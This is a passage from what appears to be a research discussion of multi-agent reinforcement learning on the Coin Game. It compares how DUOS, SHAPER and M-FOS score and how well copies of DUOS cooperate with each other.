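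The tournament version learned multipliers of 0.99 to 1.00 in every situation, which made it an ordinary REINFORCE learner. It came third of five entrants with 0.048 points per step, behind SHAPER with 0.334 and M-FOS with 0.194. Khan and colleagues had already questioned whether the Coin Game is a good test of shaping, partly because an experienced agent can win just by reaching the coins first.

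DUOS got the maximum self-play score of 1 in this game because every other entrant did worse with its copy. Two copies of DUOS still averaged only 0.014 points per step, hardly better than if they had taken coins regardless of colour. The M-FOS agents that had trained in pairs averaged 0.073.

Lee and colleagues suggest that DUOS failed to shape its co-players because its rule could only rescale the REINFORCE update. That may be true against other agents, but it doesn't explain why copies of DUOS cooperated so little with each other. The version trained only with copies used the same kind of rule, settings and number of training steps, and averaged 0.075 points per step. It began each meta-episode near zero and overtook the M-FOS pairs after the tenth inner episode. The rule could therefore produce cooperation between copies, but DUOS did not learn to use it for that when it also trained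 against other learners, scripted players and exploiters.
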